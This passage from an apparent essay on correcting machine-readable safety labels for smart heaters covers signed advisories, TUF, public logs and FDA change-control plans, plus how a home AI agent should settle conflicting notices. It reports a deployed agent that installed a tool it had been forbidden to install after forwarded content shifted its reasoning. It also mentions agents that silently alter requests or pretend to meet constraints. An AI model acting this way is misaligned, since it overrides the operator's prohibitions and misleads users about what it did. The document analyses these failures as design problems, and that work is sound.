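A mistake in a frozen declaration can also lead people to ignore declarations that are correct. If a drone pilot has FAA permission and is still blocked by DJI's no-fly zone, the pilot learns that the zone is a poor guide to where flying is allowed. An enforced zone at least requires the pilot to request an unlock. A mistaken warning is easier to dismiss, and someone who dismisses it every week may dismiss the next warning without reading it, even if it is correct.

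An owner who is tired of warnings can teach an AI agent to ignore them, although the agent doesn't get tired of them itself. Suppose the heater's maker has fixed the connector but can't remove a four-hour limit from the label. The owner overrides the limit every cold night, and the agent eventually stores this as a preference. If the agent applies the preference too broadly, it may also start to ignore "No-unattended", which is still correct.

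Freezing may also discourage makers from writing precise declarations. If "Max-6h-cont" turned out to be wrong, it would remain on the heater for 15 years as evidence against its maker. A cautious legal department might prefer "Use with care" because it will never be wrong, but that label gives almost no protection, since an agent can't compare a planned running time with it. A maker could also choose a very low limit, such as one hour, but owners would soon override it.

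This argument rests on incentives, but being able to edit a declaration doesn't guarantee precision. The Patriot Project Office could revise its warning about long running times and still left out the number of hours. A maker who can't revise a label can also state the test conditions, such as "Tested for six hours at 1,500 watts", which is more honest than being vague.

### How harmful would updates have to be?

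A simple model can compare the cost of frozen mistakes with the cost of harmful updates. Suppose a declaration is true at manufacture and has the same chance of becoming false in every later year. If the rate is λ a year, the probability that the declaration is still true after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up this probability over a product life of T years gives the average time for which the declaration is true. A frozen declaration is false for the rest of the product's life:

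average years false = T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

For λ = 0.02 and T = 15, declarations are false for an average of 2.04 years. About 74% never become false, and the other 26% are false for an average of nearly eight years.

If the maker can correct the declaration, and prompt corrections reach 60% of units, the average falls to 40% of 2.04 years, or 0.82 years. But an attacker or the maker can also send harmful updates. If these occur at a rate of 0.01 a year and each lasts half a year, they add 15 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.075 years.

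The frozen declaration is stale for 1.22 more years than the editable one, but it spends 0.075 fewer years under a harmful update. On these numbers, freezing is better only if a year under a harmful update does over 16 times as much damage (1.22 / 0.075) as a year under a stale declaration.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with some of them:

| Change to the assumptions | Freezing wins if a harmful year is worse by a factor of more than |
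|---|---:|
| None | 16.3 |
| Declarations become false at 0.05 a year | 35.6 |
| Declarations become false at 0.005 a year | 4.4 |
| Corrections reach 22% of units | 6.0 |
| Harmful updates also reach only 60% of units | 27.2 |
| Each harmful update lasts for the rest of the product's life | 1.1 |

How long a harmful update lasts has the largest effect in the table. Half a year may be reasonable for an attack that the maker discovers and reverses. It is less plausible for a limit that the maker loosened on purpose, because the maker has no reason to undo it. If every harmful update were permanent, freezing would be the better choice even if a harmful update were only slightly worse than a stale declaration. There is therefore a stronger case for freezing as protection against a maker who can't be trusted than against an outside attacker whom the maker would stop.

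The best-known input is the share of units that corrections reach. Recall figures range from about a fifth of the children's products in people's homes to nearly all the cars in some Tesla recalls. How often declarations become false is unknown, because recalls cover only the hazards that somebody found and reported, and many recalled products had no machine-readable declaration.

Even a good average for λ could mislead. Assuming that every MCP server changed at the same typical daily rate, Bharti predicted that 35.8% would change within 30 days. The measured share was 11.9%, because a few servers made most of the changes. Hazards may be just as unevenly distributed across products. If a tenth of products had a rate of 0.2 a year and the rest had a rate of zero, λ would still average 0.02, but the average time under a false declaration would fall from 2.04 years to 1.02, and the break-even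 factor from 16.3 to 8.2.

The rate of harmful updates is also unknown. The model's assumption puts about 0.5% of units under a harmful update at any moment. Kraishan's search found no obvious poisoning, with an upper limit of 0.027% of servers. Counting only the repositories from which the scanner recovered tool definitions would raise that limit to about 0.09%. Both limits are well below 0.5%, which suggests that the model may overstate the benefit of freezing. But the comparison is rough, since the search covered software tools rather than heaters and the scanner couldn't detect disguised attacks.

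Whether a stale label does as much harm as a malicious one depends on what else protects the user. If the heater cuts its own power after four hours, neither label is likely to cause a fire by extending the running time. If the label is the only limit, an attacker who removes it could do far more harm than a stale label that allows two hours too many. A stale label that is too strict may cause only a cold room, so counting it the same as a dangerous one makes freezing look worse than it is.

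The model also assumes that every update is either a correction or a harmful change. DJI's 2025 update both corrected the map and removed the enforcement. DJI would count it as a correction and Schulman would count it as a harmful change.

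## How can a declaration be corrected without letting anyone rewrite it?

A maker can leave the original declaration unchanged and publish signed, numbered advisories that take precedence over it. The heater's label still reads "Max-6h-cont", which preserves the record for investigators, while the controller applies the limit in the newest valid advisory for that model and firmware. An attacker would have to forge a signature or steal the signing key to change the limit.

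Issuing a separate advisory fits Jang-woo's plan in *Physical AI Safety* better than editing the label would, because the Fixed Label never changes. An agent that follows the advisory is reading a second statement from the same maker, so it isn't inferring a limit either. The Common Security Advisory Framework, an open standard for reporting software flaws, already works similarly. Each notice has an identifier and a revision history, and lists the affected and fixed versions of a product.

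### An advisory for the heater

Suppose the heater is model KW-15 and its maker has confirmed that the connector overheats. The advisory might look like this:

```
{
  "advisory": 2,
  "supersedes": 1,
  "declaration_hash": "9c41...e07b",
  "models": ["KW-15"],
  "made": "2024-10 to 2025-03",
  "firmware": "below 2.1",
  "original_limit": "Max-6h-cont",
  "new_limit_hours": 4,
  "limit_if_out_of_date_hours": 2,
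  "reason": "Connector can overheat after 4 hours",
  "issued": "2026-11-16"
}
```

Advisory 1 covered only heaters made in October 2024. The maker then found the same connector in later batches, so advisory 2 covers a longer period. Heaters with firmware 2.1 draw less power and keep the six-hour limit. The hash ties the advisory to the exact text of the original labels.

The maker signs the advisory and puts it on a server, where a controller can look it up by the vendor and product numbers that the heater reports. The Connectivity Standards Alliance keeps a public ledger of certified Matter products under the same numbers, which could also store the advisory's address. The controller can also use a copy from another server or the owner's phone, because the signature reveals any alteration. As with a Manufacturer Usage Description file, the heater doesn't need new firmware.

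The controller then checks that an authorised key signed the file, that the file's number is higher than the last one accepted, that the hash matches this heater's labels, and that the model, date of manufacture and firmware match. If the heater doesn't report its date of manufacture, the controller can apply the four-hour limit anyway, which means two fewer hours of heating.

The controller records which advisory was in force each time the agent turned on the heater. After a fire, an investigator could compare that record with the maker's published advisories to determine what safety information the agent had.

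### The Update Framework

A signature shows who wrote an advisory, but not whether it is the latest. An attacker who controls a home's router could deliver advisory 1, with its valid signature, and hold back advisory 2.

TUF, short for The Update Framework, is a specification for preventing this kind of attack on software updates. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers (programs that install and update software). TUF works with any kind of file, so a maker could use it for advisories. It divides authority among four roles, and each role signs its own file with a version number and an expiry date:

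| Role | What its file contains | Use for the heater | Where the keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Replacing a lost or stolen key | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Approving advisory 2 | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Showing which lists of advisories belong together | Offline |
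| Timestamp | The version number and usually the hash of the current snapshot | Confirming, perhaps daily, that the snapshot is the latest | Online |

The controller starts with the timestamp file, which is small enough to download often. If it points to a new snapshot, the controller downloads the snapshot, the targets file and the advisory in that order, and checks each against the file before it. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a server uses it automatically, so TUF gives it the least power. A thief could make an old snapshot look current until that snapshot expired, but could not forge an advisory.

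Version numbers stop an attacker from restoring old files. Suppose the controller has accepted version 8 of the targets file, which lists advisory 2, and the attacker sends version 7, which lists only advisory 1. The controller rejects it because 7 is lower than 8. This does not protect a new controller, which has no record of version 8 and would accept version 7 if the file passed every other check.

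Expiry dates cover that gap, and also the case where an attacker withholds everything new. If the maker signs a timestamp every day and each one lasts 48 hours, an attacker can hide a new advisory for at most two days before the controller detects a problem. Even then, the expired timestamp shows only that the controller's information may be out of date. The controller still doesn't have the advisory, because signatures can't restore a blocked connection.

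Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, calls these regular signatures "heartbeats". Its *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes them as "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a narrow threat. They seem more worthwhile for safety advisories, because a missing one also reveals a broken connection or a maker that has closed. A controller that has received no advisory for a year can't otherwise tell whether the maker issued one. Heartbeats give it a statement, signed by the maker within the past two days, that advisory 2 is the latest, although the maker may still be investigating a hazard it hasn't announced.

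This requires about 5,500 signatures over a 15-year product life. A server can produce them automatically, but if the server fails, every controller will treat its records as expired. The Chromecast failure came from a similar mistake, letting a ten-year certificate expire.

An attacker who has stolen keys can also publish a file with a very high version number. Controllers that accept it will reject the maker's next genuine file as too old. Under TUF, the maker fixes this by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys, which makes each controller delete its stored timestamp and snapshot and accept lower version numbers again.

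### What an offline device should do when its record expires

TUF detects an expired record but leaves the response to whoever builds the application. The heater's controller could stop the heater, carry on under the last known limit, or fall back to a stricter one:

| Response | Three-day internet outage in winter | Attacker hides the four-hour advisory | Attacker hides a warning that the plug sparks when switched on |
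|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No heat | No danger | No danger |
| Continue at six hours | Normal heat | Connector may overheat | Plug may spark |
| Fall back to two hours | Heat with breaks | Connector stays cool | Plug may spark, perhaps more often |

Stopping is the safest response to an unknown hazard and the worst one to an outage, and outages are surely far more common than attacks. It also lets anyone who can cut the internet connection turn off the heating. That might be acceptable for a toy, but not for a ventilator that keeps someone breathing. Continuing has the opposite weakness, because it gives the attacker exactly what the attack was for. (The Manufacturer Usage Description standard leans towards continuing, at least for a time.)

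The two-hour fallback is a reasonable compromise for the heater, but it works only against hazards that grow with running time. With the faulty plug, shorter runs could increase the danger by switching the heater on more often. The maker also has to choose the fallback in advance, because an offline controller can't retrieve one. Ideally the original declaration would include it, so that even a heater that has never been online has a fallback.

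Expiry also depends on a clock. A controller that loses power may restart with the wrong date and accept a record that expired years ago, or reject one that is still valid. TUF lists incorrect clocks among its open questions. As a partial defence, the controller can store the latest date it has received in a signed file and treat any earlier clock reading as wrong.

### Public logs

Signatures don't stop a maker from sending different advisories to different homes, or from replacing an embarrassing one after an accident. An append-only log makes both harder because it is a public list that accepts new entries but reveals any attempt to alter or remove an old one.

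The web already relies on such logs. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari require evidence that the issuer of a website's certificate submitted it to public logs. The website's owner can search these logs for certificates that someone obtained for the site without permission.

Most of these logs use a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes this final hash. To prove that advisory 2 is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The controller combines them with the advisory's own hash and checks that the result matches the published final hash. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

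If controllers refused any advisory without such a proof, a maker could not change a limit privately. A consumer group could find every time a maker raised a limit, and a regulator could see how long a correction took after the first complaint. But a log can't block a bad advisory or reveal a warning the maker never wrote, and it is useful only if somebody reads it. Its operator could also show one version to the heater's owner and another to the regulator, so independent observers need to compare final hashes.

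### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A one-way rule lets a maker tighten a limit easily but requires more authority to loosen it. The rule is meant to stop a maker from relaxing its own limits for bad reasons, the case in which freezing the declaration looked most attractive.

To apply the rule, software needs a definition of "tighter". One option is to count a change as tightening if the old statement already permitted everything the new one permits. For example, an advisory that reduces the limit from six hours to four, both at up to 1,500 watts, is a tightening, and a controller can check that from the numbers. Withdrawing the advisory would count as loosening because it would restore the six-hour limit.

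Suppose the maker, a testing laboratory and a safety regulator each hold a key. Any one of them could tighten the heater's limit, but loosening it would take two signatures. The maker could set this up in TUF by having the targets role delegate a "tighten" folder to a group that needs one signature and a "loosen" folder to a group that needs two. But TUF doesn't interpret the files, so the controller would still have to check that an advisory in the "tighten" folder tightens the limit.

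Under such a rule, DJI would have needed a second signature to replace its no-fly zones with warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration might well have signed, since it doesn't require geofencing. DJI and the agency would then have made the decision jointly, perhaps with the same result.

Making the limit easy to tighten can also do harm. An attacker with one stolen key could lower the limit to zero and turn off the heating in every home that has a KW-15. A rule that a single signature cannot take the limit below two hours, for example, would prevent this. But a genuine instruction to stop using the heater immediately would then have to wait for a second signature.

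Some changes to a declaration neither clearly tighten nor clearly loosen it. A limit of four hours at 2,000 watts allows more power but less time than a limit of six hours at 1,500 watts. An instruction to leave the fan running after a fault is neither tighter nor looser than one to cut the power at the wall. A ventilator can deliver too much air or too little, so a lower limit isn't always safer. When software can't tell whether a change is tighter or looser, the cautious default is to treat it as looser, though this delays corrections that replace a wrong action with the right one.

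### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a change before the maker is ready to make it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress explicitly authorised in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers devices that use AI, whose makers often want to retrain them on new data. A plan has three parts:

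- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and leaves the device unchanged. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA review, so the maker can't loosen the pass marks after seeing the results. The current edition, FDA (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts.

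One invented example in the guidance is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. Because the plan sets both conditions, nobody has to decide whether an alarm that sounds less often is "tighter". In a variation, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't cover prediction, so the maker would have to apply again before advertising it.

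Under the guidance, the maker should also update the labelling when it releases a change to the product, and should leave out changes that the available version doesn't have. FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. TUF's version numbers block rollbacks, even legitimate ones like this, so a maker using TUF would have to carry out such a plan by issuing the old software under a new, higher number.

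Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, is a real example. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and IMVARIA developed the second, which adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity, under an FDA-authorised plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

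| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom the software correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse, and version 2 passed easily. The results don't show that it is better, because both intervals include zero. The evidence is also fairly limited, since IMVARIA staff co-wrote the study and the patients were the same ones the company had used to validate version 1.

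Version 2 also has a fallback. The system used version 1 for the 29 patients with no lung measurement, much as the heater's controller would use the two-hour limit when its information was incomplete.

A ten-point margin could be dangerous if a maker compared each version only with the previous one. Three updates that each lowered detection by just under ten points could take it from 41% to about 11%. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous version, which prevents this gradual decline.

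Few devices have such plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that FDA authorised in 2024. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on plans for all medical devices as a priority. For 2027, the agency wants to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

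Regulators elsewhere are following. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The forum limits planned changes to those that keep the software within its original intended use (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). It expects most revisions of a plan to need new authorisation.

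A testing laboratory could treat the heater the same way. It might approve any limit from two to six hours, together with the temperature test that each new limit has to pass. The maker could then lower the limit from six hours to four within a day and raise it back to six after fixing the connector, but would need a new approval for seven.

### Safety arguments that respond to evidence

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE developed conditional safety certificates for systems that connect to one another after sale. Each certificate states which guarantees hold under which conditions. Engineers work these out before the sale, and an assessor approves the whole set. The device then checks the conditions as it runs. The heater's certificate might allow six hours if the room is below 25 °C and the firmware is 2.1 or later, four hours if the room temperature is unknown, and none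 if the tip-over switch has failed.

Such a certificate can give different answers as circumstances change without being altered, but it can't cover a hazard nobody foresaw, such as the weak connector.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that a case written before deployment can become wrong or obsolete in operation. A dynamic safety case can respond to more unexpected events because it connects parts of the argument to measurements from the running system. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli. It adds that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires indicators that show when a claim in the safety case may be false, and action to reduce the added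 risk.

For the heater, the claim might be that the connector overheats in at most one in 500 six-hour runs. Suppose the maker's tests suggested one in 1,000, and it gives them the weight of 1,000 runs. Sensors in customers' homes then record five cases of overheating in another 1,000 runs. A simple Bayesian update, which combines the earlier estimate with the new counts, gives

(1 + 5) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.003

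or three in 1,000. The claim allowed two in 1,000, so it no longer holds and the maker has a reason to issue an advisory.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work that uses counts in this way and proposes using subjective logic, which represents uncertainty as a number separate from belief and disbelief. In its usual form, uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) after n observations, so it is 0.5 after two successful runs and 0.002 after 998. An agent could therefore distinguish a limit supported by little evidence from one that the evidence contradicts.

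Using the measurements is harder than taking them. According to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), current approaches give limited guidance on using measurements to keep the argument and the system up to date. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, has software check the argument continuously but forbids it to take control. The check's result is therefore a declaration that something else has to act on. The heater also needs a temperature sensor at the connector, but a maker that didn't suspect the connector would have had little reason to fit one.

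### When the maker closes or loses its keys

All of these arrangements need somebody to maintain them, and a heater can easily outlast its maker.

| Arrangement | If the maker closes | If the maker loses its signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| Signed advisories | Timestamps expire within days, and controllers use the fallback limit | The maker can appoint new keys if enough root keys survive |
| Public log | Past entries survive if somebody else runs the log | Past entries survive, but the maker can't sign new advisories to add |
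| Change control plan | The device stays at its last version | The approval stands, but the maker can't deliver signed updates |
| Conditional certificate | The device keeps checking its conditions, but nobody adds new ones | The same, until the maker sets up new keys |
| Dynamic safety case | Sensors may keep working, but nobody revises the argument | The maker can revise the argument but can't sign the resulting advisory |

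TUF reduces the risk from lost keys by spreading authority over several. If a maker has five root keys and requires three signatures, it can lose two and still appoint replacements, and a thief needs three to take over. Requiring four signatures would make theft harder, but the maker could then no longer appoint replacements after losing two keys. Controllers accept a new set of root keys only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. The maker keeps every past root file available so that a controller that has been offline for three years can work through the changes in order.

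If a thief gets enough root keys, the TUF specification advises assuming that attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". The damage should be smaller for a system that distributes only advisories. The thief could raise the heater's limit to twelve hours but could not install software, and a timer inside the heater would still cut the current. The maker could send controllers a new root file through an ordinary app update if it had kept the key for app updates separate.

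A maker that knows it is closing can sign a last set of files with cautious limits and a distant expiry date. This keeps heaters from needlessly dropping to two hours, but nobody could correct those limits if another fault appeared. The maker could instead hand its keys to a testing laboratory or a regulator, which would have to keep signing timestamps and watching for reports of new hazards. That small job for one heater would become very large if it covered every product whose maker has gone out of business.

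## What should an agent do when a declaration conflicts with later evidence?

Signed advisories let a controller check who wrote a correction and whether it is the latest one. The agent still needs a rule for when the correction and the label differ, and much of its evidence will be weaker than a signed advisory. It might have only a web page, a recall notice that seems to match, or the owner's remark about a burning smell.

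An agent could plausibly obey the label as written, treat it as a minimum level of caution, weigh it as one piece of evidence, or refer every conflict to the user. A mixture of these four rules works fairly well for simple limits such as running time. It fails when a label forbids the action that a recall requires, or when the user who gives permission isn't the person at risk.

### Four positions

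Under the Fixed Label proposal, the agent obeys the label as written. *Making the Physical World Callable for AI* describes the maker's boundaries as limits the agent must respect "as-is". US law treats pesticide labels in much the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Pesticide Labeling Consistency* repeats the saying that "The label is the law". The federal statute, as published by govinfo, forbids using a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling".

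Later information doesn't automatically override a pesticide label. Washington State University's *Crop Protection Guide* warns growers that if the guide and the label disagree, they must follow the label. According to Pesticide Environmental Stewardship's *How to Deal with Label Changes*, people with old stock can usually follow the label on the container until the stock runs out, although a state rule or, rarely, a federal stop-use order may prevent this.

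The best argument for literal obedience is that it keeps an agent from talking itself out of a limit. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. Forwarded content that nobody meant as an attack made the general instruction seem more relevant, and the agent installed the tool. It later explained that the benefits were so high that they "surely" invalidated the order to stand down. The paper concludes that software should enforce prohibitions, because an agent can always find reasons to outweigh a message.

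Under the second rule, the agent may be stricter than the label but never looser. *Mesa-core*, a software library that controls what agents may do in Home Assistant, treats the owner's rules in a similar way. An owner can set rules for a device, a room or a type of device, and the library applies the strictest one. It blocks anything it can't verify.

Airlines follow a similar rule for broken equipment. A minimum equipment list sets out which items on an aircraft may be out of order when it flies. Each airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type, and the international definition in SKYbrary's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* requires the airline's version to match the master or be stricter. Under FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), airlines can ignore interim revisions to the master list and early grants of new permission, but they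 must adopt standard revisions, normally within 90 days, though they may have less time if a revision withdraws a permission.

The case for tightening only is that stopping the heater too late could burn down the house, which is far worse than the cold room left by stopping it too early. Someone who plants false evidence can also only make the agent more cautious. But doing less isn't always safer. EPA's *Minimum Application Rates* quotes the US statute that lets people apply less pesticide than the label specifies "unless the labeling specifically prohibits" it. A steam steriliser for babies' bottles would need the same exception, because an agent that cut an eight-minute cycle to four would leave germs on bottles that looked clean.

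*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) provides a theoretical basis for weighing a declaration as evidence. It studies reward functions, the numerical goals that designers give AI agents. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and can't foresee the rest. The agent should therefore treat the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

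The heater's label could be read in the same way. Suppose again that its maker tested it for six hours at 1,500 watts, which uses 9 kilowatt-hours, and later added the 2,000-watt setting. "Max-6h-cont" could mean six hours at any power, or it could mean 9 kilowatt-hours of heat, which the new setting produces in four and a half hours. An agent that can't tell which reading is right can satisfy both by stopping the heater after four and a half hours at 2,000 watts.

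This approach can use evidence that the other rules ignore, and it works even if nobody has issued an advisory. But it is easy to get wrong. A connector's temperature depends more on the current through it than on the total energy used, so four and a half hours may still be too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use doubt about the designer's meaning to make an agent plan more cautiously, so their work gives little support for running the heater longer. Letting a home agent freely relax or tighten the limits on safety labels extrapolates from their theory, and nobody seems to have proposed it.

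*Physical AI Safety* leaves the decision to the user. In its example, a user has scheduled a cat feeder for 8 p.m. but has already run it twice by hand that day, and the label reads "max-daily-2x". Jang-woo writes that there is "only one correct response", which is to point out the limit and ask whether to proceed. If the user says yes, the user is responsible for the decision and its consequences. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, also expects an agent to explain a contradiction and ask, and counts resolving it silently as a failure. The user may know something that the maker and the agent don't, such as that the cat knocked over its second meal.

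### A decision procedure

A practical procedure can combine parts of all four:

1. Identify the product, its date of manufacture and its firmware.
2. Check that the label covers that version and the planned use.
3. Look for later advisories and recalls, and note when the search last succeeded.
4. Authenticate whatever turns up.
5. Classify each constraint as a limit, a condition or a duty to act.
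6. Compute what now binds.
7. Act, ask or refuse.
8. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

Airworthiness directives are a useful model for several of these steps. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part that is likely to exist in others of the same design. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the directive takes precedence if it conflicts with the manufacturer's service document it draws on. It also applies to a product modified or repaired in the affected area. If the modification interferes with the required work, the operator needs the FAA's approval for another method.

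The same rule would help with a recalled heater that has a new connector but still matches the recall notice. The agent would keep applying the recall until the maker or a regulator confirmed the repair. It would accept a repair receipt signed by the maker, but not the owner's word alone.

Authentication determines whether a text can change the limit or only inform the agent, so an annotation from an unknown tool server deserves no more trust than a web page. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models treat instructions inside files, quoted text and tool outputs as information by default. The chain of command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* consists of OpenAI, developers and users, so a heater's maker appears to have no place of its own in it. A label that reaches the agent through a tool is therefore also information, unless the developer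 has told the agent to treat authenticated safety limits as binding.

The agent should compute the limit as a separate step, preferably in ordinary software, because language models are bad at carrying a constraint from one place to another. In *SEAM* (2026), an agent that had seen an everyday constraint, such as a budget, only on another screen violated it at least 92.6% of the time. The controller should then store the result outside the conversation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares runs in which agents took the same early steps and went wrong only after the constraint was no longer in their working history.

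An agent cannot carry out some recall instructions. In November 2024, Govee recalled about 512,500 smart heaters in the United States after 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) told owners to stop using the heaters immediately, unplug them and cut the cord. An agent could switch a heater off and refuse to turn it on again, but only a person could unplug it and cut the cord. The wireless controls were also part of the fire risk, so the agent could not be sure that switching the heater off remotely would be enough.

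If the agent refuses, it should offer an alternative. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies agents' responses to requests whose constraints can't all be met by whether they only explain the problem, explain it and offer an alternative, silently change the request, or pretend to have met it. If a parent asks for eight hours of heat and the heater's limit is two, the agent could suggest warming the room before bedtime and using the central heating afterwards. Turning the heater off after two hours without telling anyone would be a silent change, and the parent might not notice until the child woke up cold.

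The record should include notices that the agent decided not to apply. The FAA, for example, requires airlines to document why a compulsory revision doesn't apply to their aircraft. After a fire, an investigator could then see whether the agent had missed a recall or had found it and judged that it covered a different model.

### Three notices for one heater

For example, a KW-15 heater is labeled "Max-6h-cont" and has no earlier advisories. At 8 p.m., a parent asks the agent to keep a bedroom warm for five hours, which the label allows. The agent then finds one of three notices.

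In the first case, the agent finds a signed advisory that cuts the limit to two hours for this model and firmware. The lower limit applies, so the heater turns off at 10 p.m., and the agent tells the parent in advance. Strictly speaking, the label and the advisory don't conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as a new instruction that can't be satisfied together with the original, and a two-hour run satisfies both.

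If the advisory arrives when the heater has already been on for three hours, the agent should switch it off immediately, because an overheating connector gets more dangerous while the agent waits. By contrast, an airline that has already postponed a repair when the master list becomes stricter can usually keep the old deadline for that repair. That leeway makes sense for repairs planned days ahead.

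In the second case, the agent finds an unsigned web page that gives the limit as ten hours. The page may be correct, but the agent can't tell whether the maker, a careless reviewer or an attacker wrote it, so the six-hour limit still applies. If an unsigned page instead reported fires after two hours, the agent shouldn't treat the report as binding either, since anyone could then turn off a family's heating by publishing a false warning. But it should look for confirmation, tell the parent, and choose a shorter run if the room will stay warm enough.

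In the third case, the agent finds a signed notice that permits ten hours with exactly this firmware, perhaps because the new version draws less power. The parent now wants the heater on for eight hours, and the four positions disagree about the limit:

| Notice | Obey as written | Tighten only | Weigh as evidence | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, two hours | Two, if the maker's notices count as part of the label | Two | Almost certainly two | Two, unless the user chooses six |
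| Unsigned, ten hours | Six | Six | Probably six | Six, unless the user chooses ten |
| Signed, ten hours | Six, or ten if the maker's notices count | Six | Probably ten | Ten, if the user agrees |

Pesticide law is strict about labels, but Bugwood Wiki's *Pesticide Labeling* explains that a US state can register additional uses for a pesticide to meet a special local need. The permission is valid only in the area it names, and anyone who relies on it must have a copy of the supplementary label. The heater's ten-hour notice is similar because it comes from an identifiable authority, covers one firmware version and is available to the agent.

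The agent should treat this notice as a permission it may decline, as airlines can with early permissions. If nobody needs more than six hours, the agent loses nothing by staying at six. If the parent wants eight, the agent can use the new limit, provided the notice meets any stricter approval rule for loosening limits, such as a second signature. An agent that always refused to go beyond six would be enforcing a restriction that the maker had tested and withdrawn.

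### When no action satisfies both instructions

Running limits are easy to combine because each one permits every shorter time. A six-hour limit permits any run from zero to six hours, and a two-hour limit permits any run from zero to two. Both permit the runs from zero to two hours. In general, for limits of a and b hours:

[0, a] ∩ [0, b] = [0, min(a, b)]

Leaving the heater off satisfies every limit, however many there are, because zero is within all of them. It also satisfies "no-unattended". Taking the strictest rule therefore works as long as doing nothing is acceptable.

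Suppose a fan heater's label forbids switching it off above 45 °C, because the fan has to carry heat away from the element, but a recall tells owners to switch it off at once. At 50 °C, no action satisfies both instructions, so neither is stricter than the other.

*Physical AI Safety* includes a sample file that contains a conflict even before any recall. The file describes a heater action called "Keep Warm", with a rule against turning off above 45 °C and a maximum running time of ten minutes. According to the accompanying text, the action ends after ten minutes even if the sensors fail. If the heater is at 50 °C after ten minutes, the time limit requires it to turn off, but the temperature rule forbids it. The file also requires the heater to stop at its 60 °C target, which conflicts with the 45 °C rule if both figures refer to the same temperature. A maker could find such mistakes before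 sale with a simple program that checks whether "on" or "off" is allowed at every combination of temperature and running time.

If the conflict appears after sale, the agent should first look for an action that serves both purposes. Some fan heaters can turn off the heating element and leave the fan running. That would remove the source of heat, which is the purpose of the recall, while still cooling the casing, which is the purpose of the label. But the agent can find this solution only if it knows the reason for each instruction, and a 16-character label has little room for reasons. If the recall concerned the fan motor, leaving the fan on would be the wrong choice.

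If no such action exists, the agent needs an order of precedence, and existing law doesn't always favour the newer or more general text. An FAA airworthiness directive overrides the manufacturer's document, but a US regulation on pesticide use, as published by FindLaw, gives way to the instructions on a product's label. These rules are compatible if precedence depends on what the author had considered. The FAA knows which document it is modifying, whereas the author of a general pesticide rule can't consider every product.

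The agent should therefore follow a recall that explicitly cancels the 45 °C rule without further question. A recall that doesn't mention the rule is harder to judge, because its author may not have known that a sudden stop is dangerous. The agent should probably still follow it if it is authentic, matches the model and warns of fire, since its author had evidence that the label's author lacked. The agent should also warn everyone at home that the casing may stay hot.

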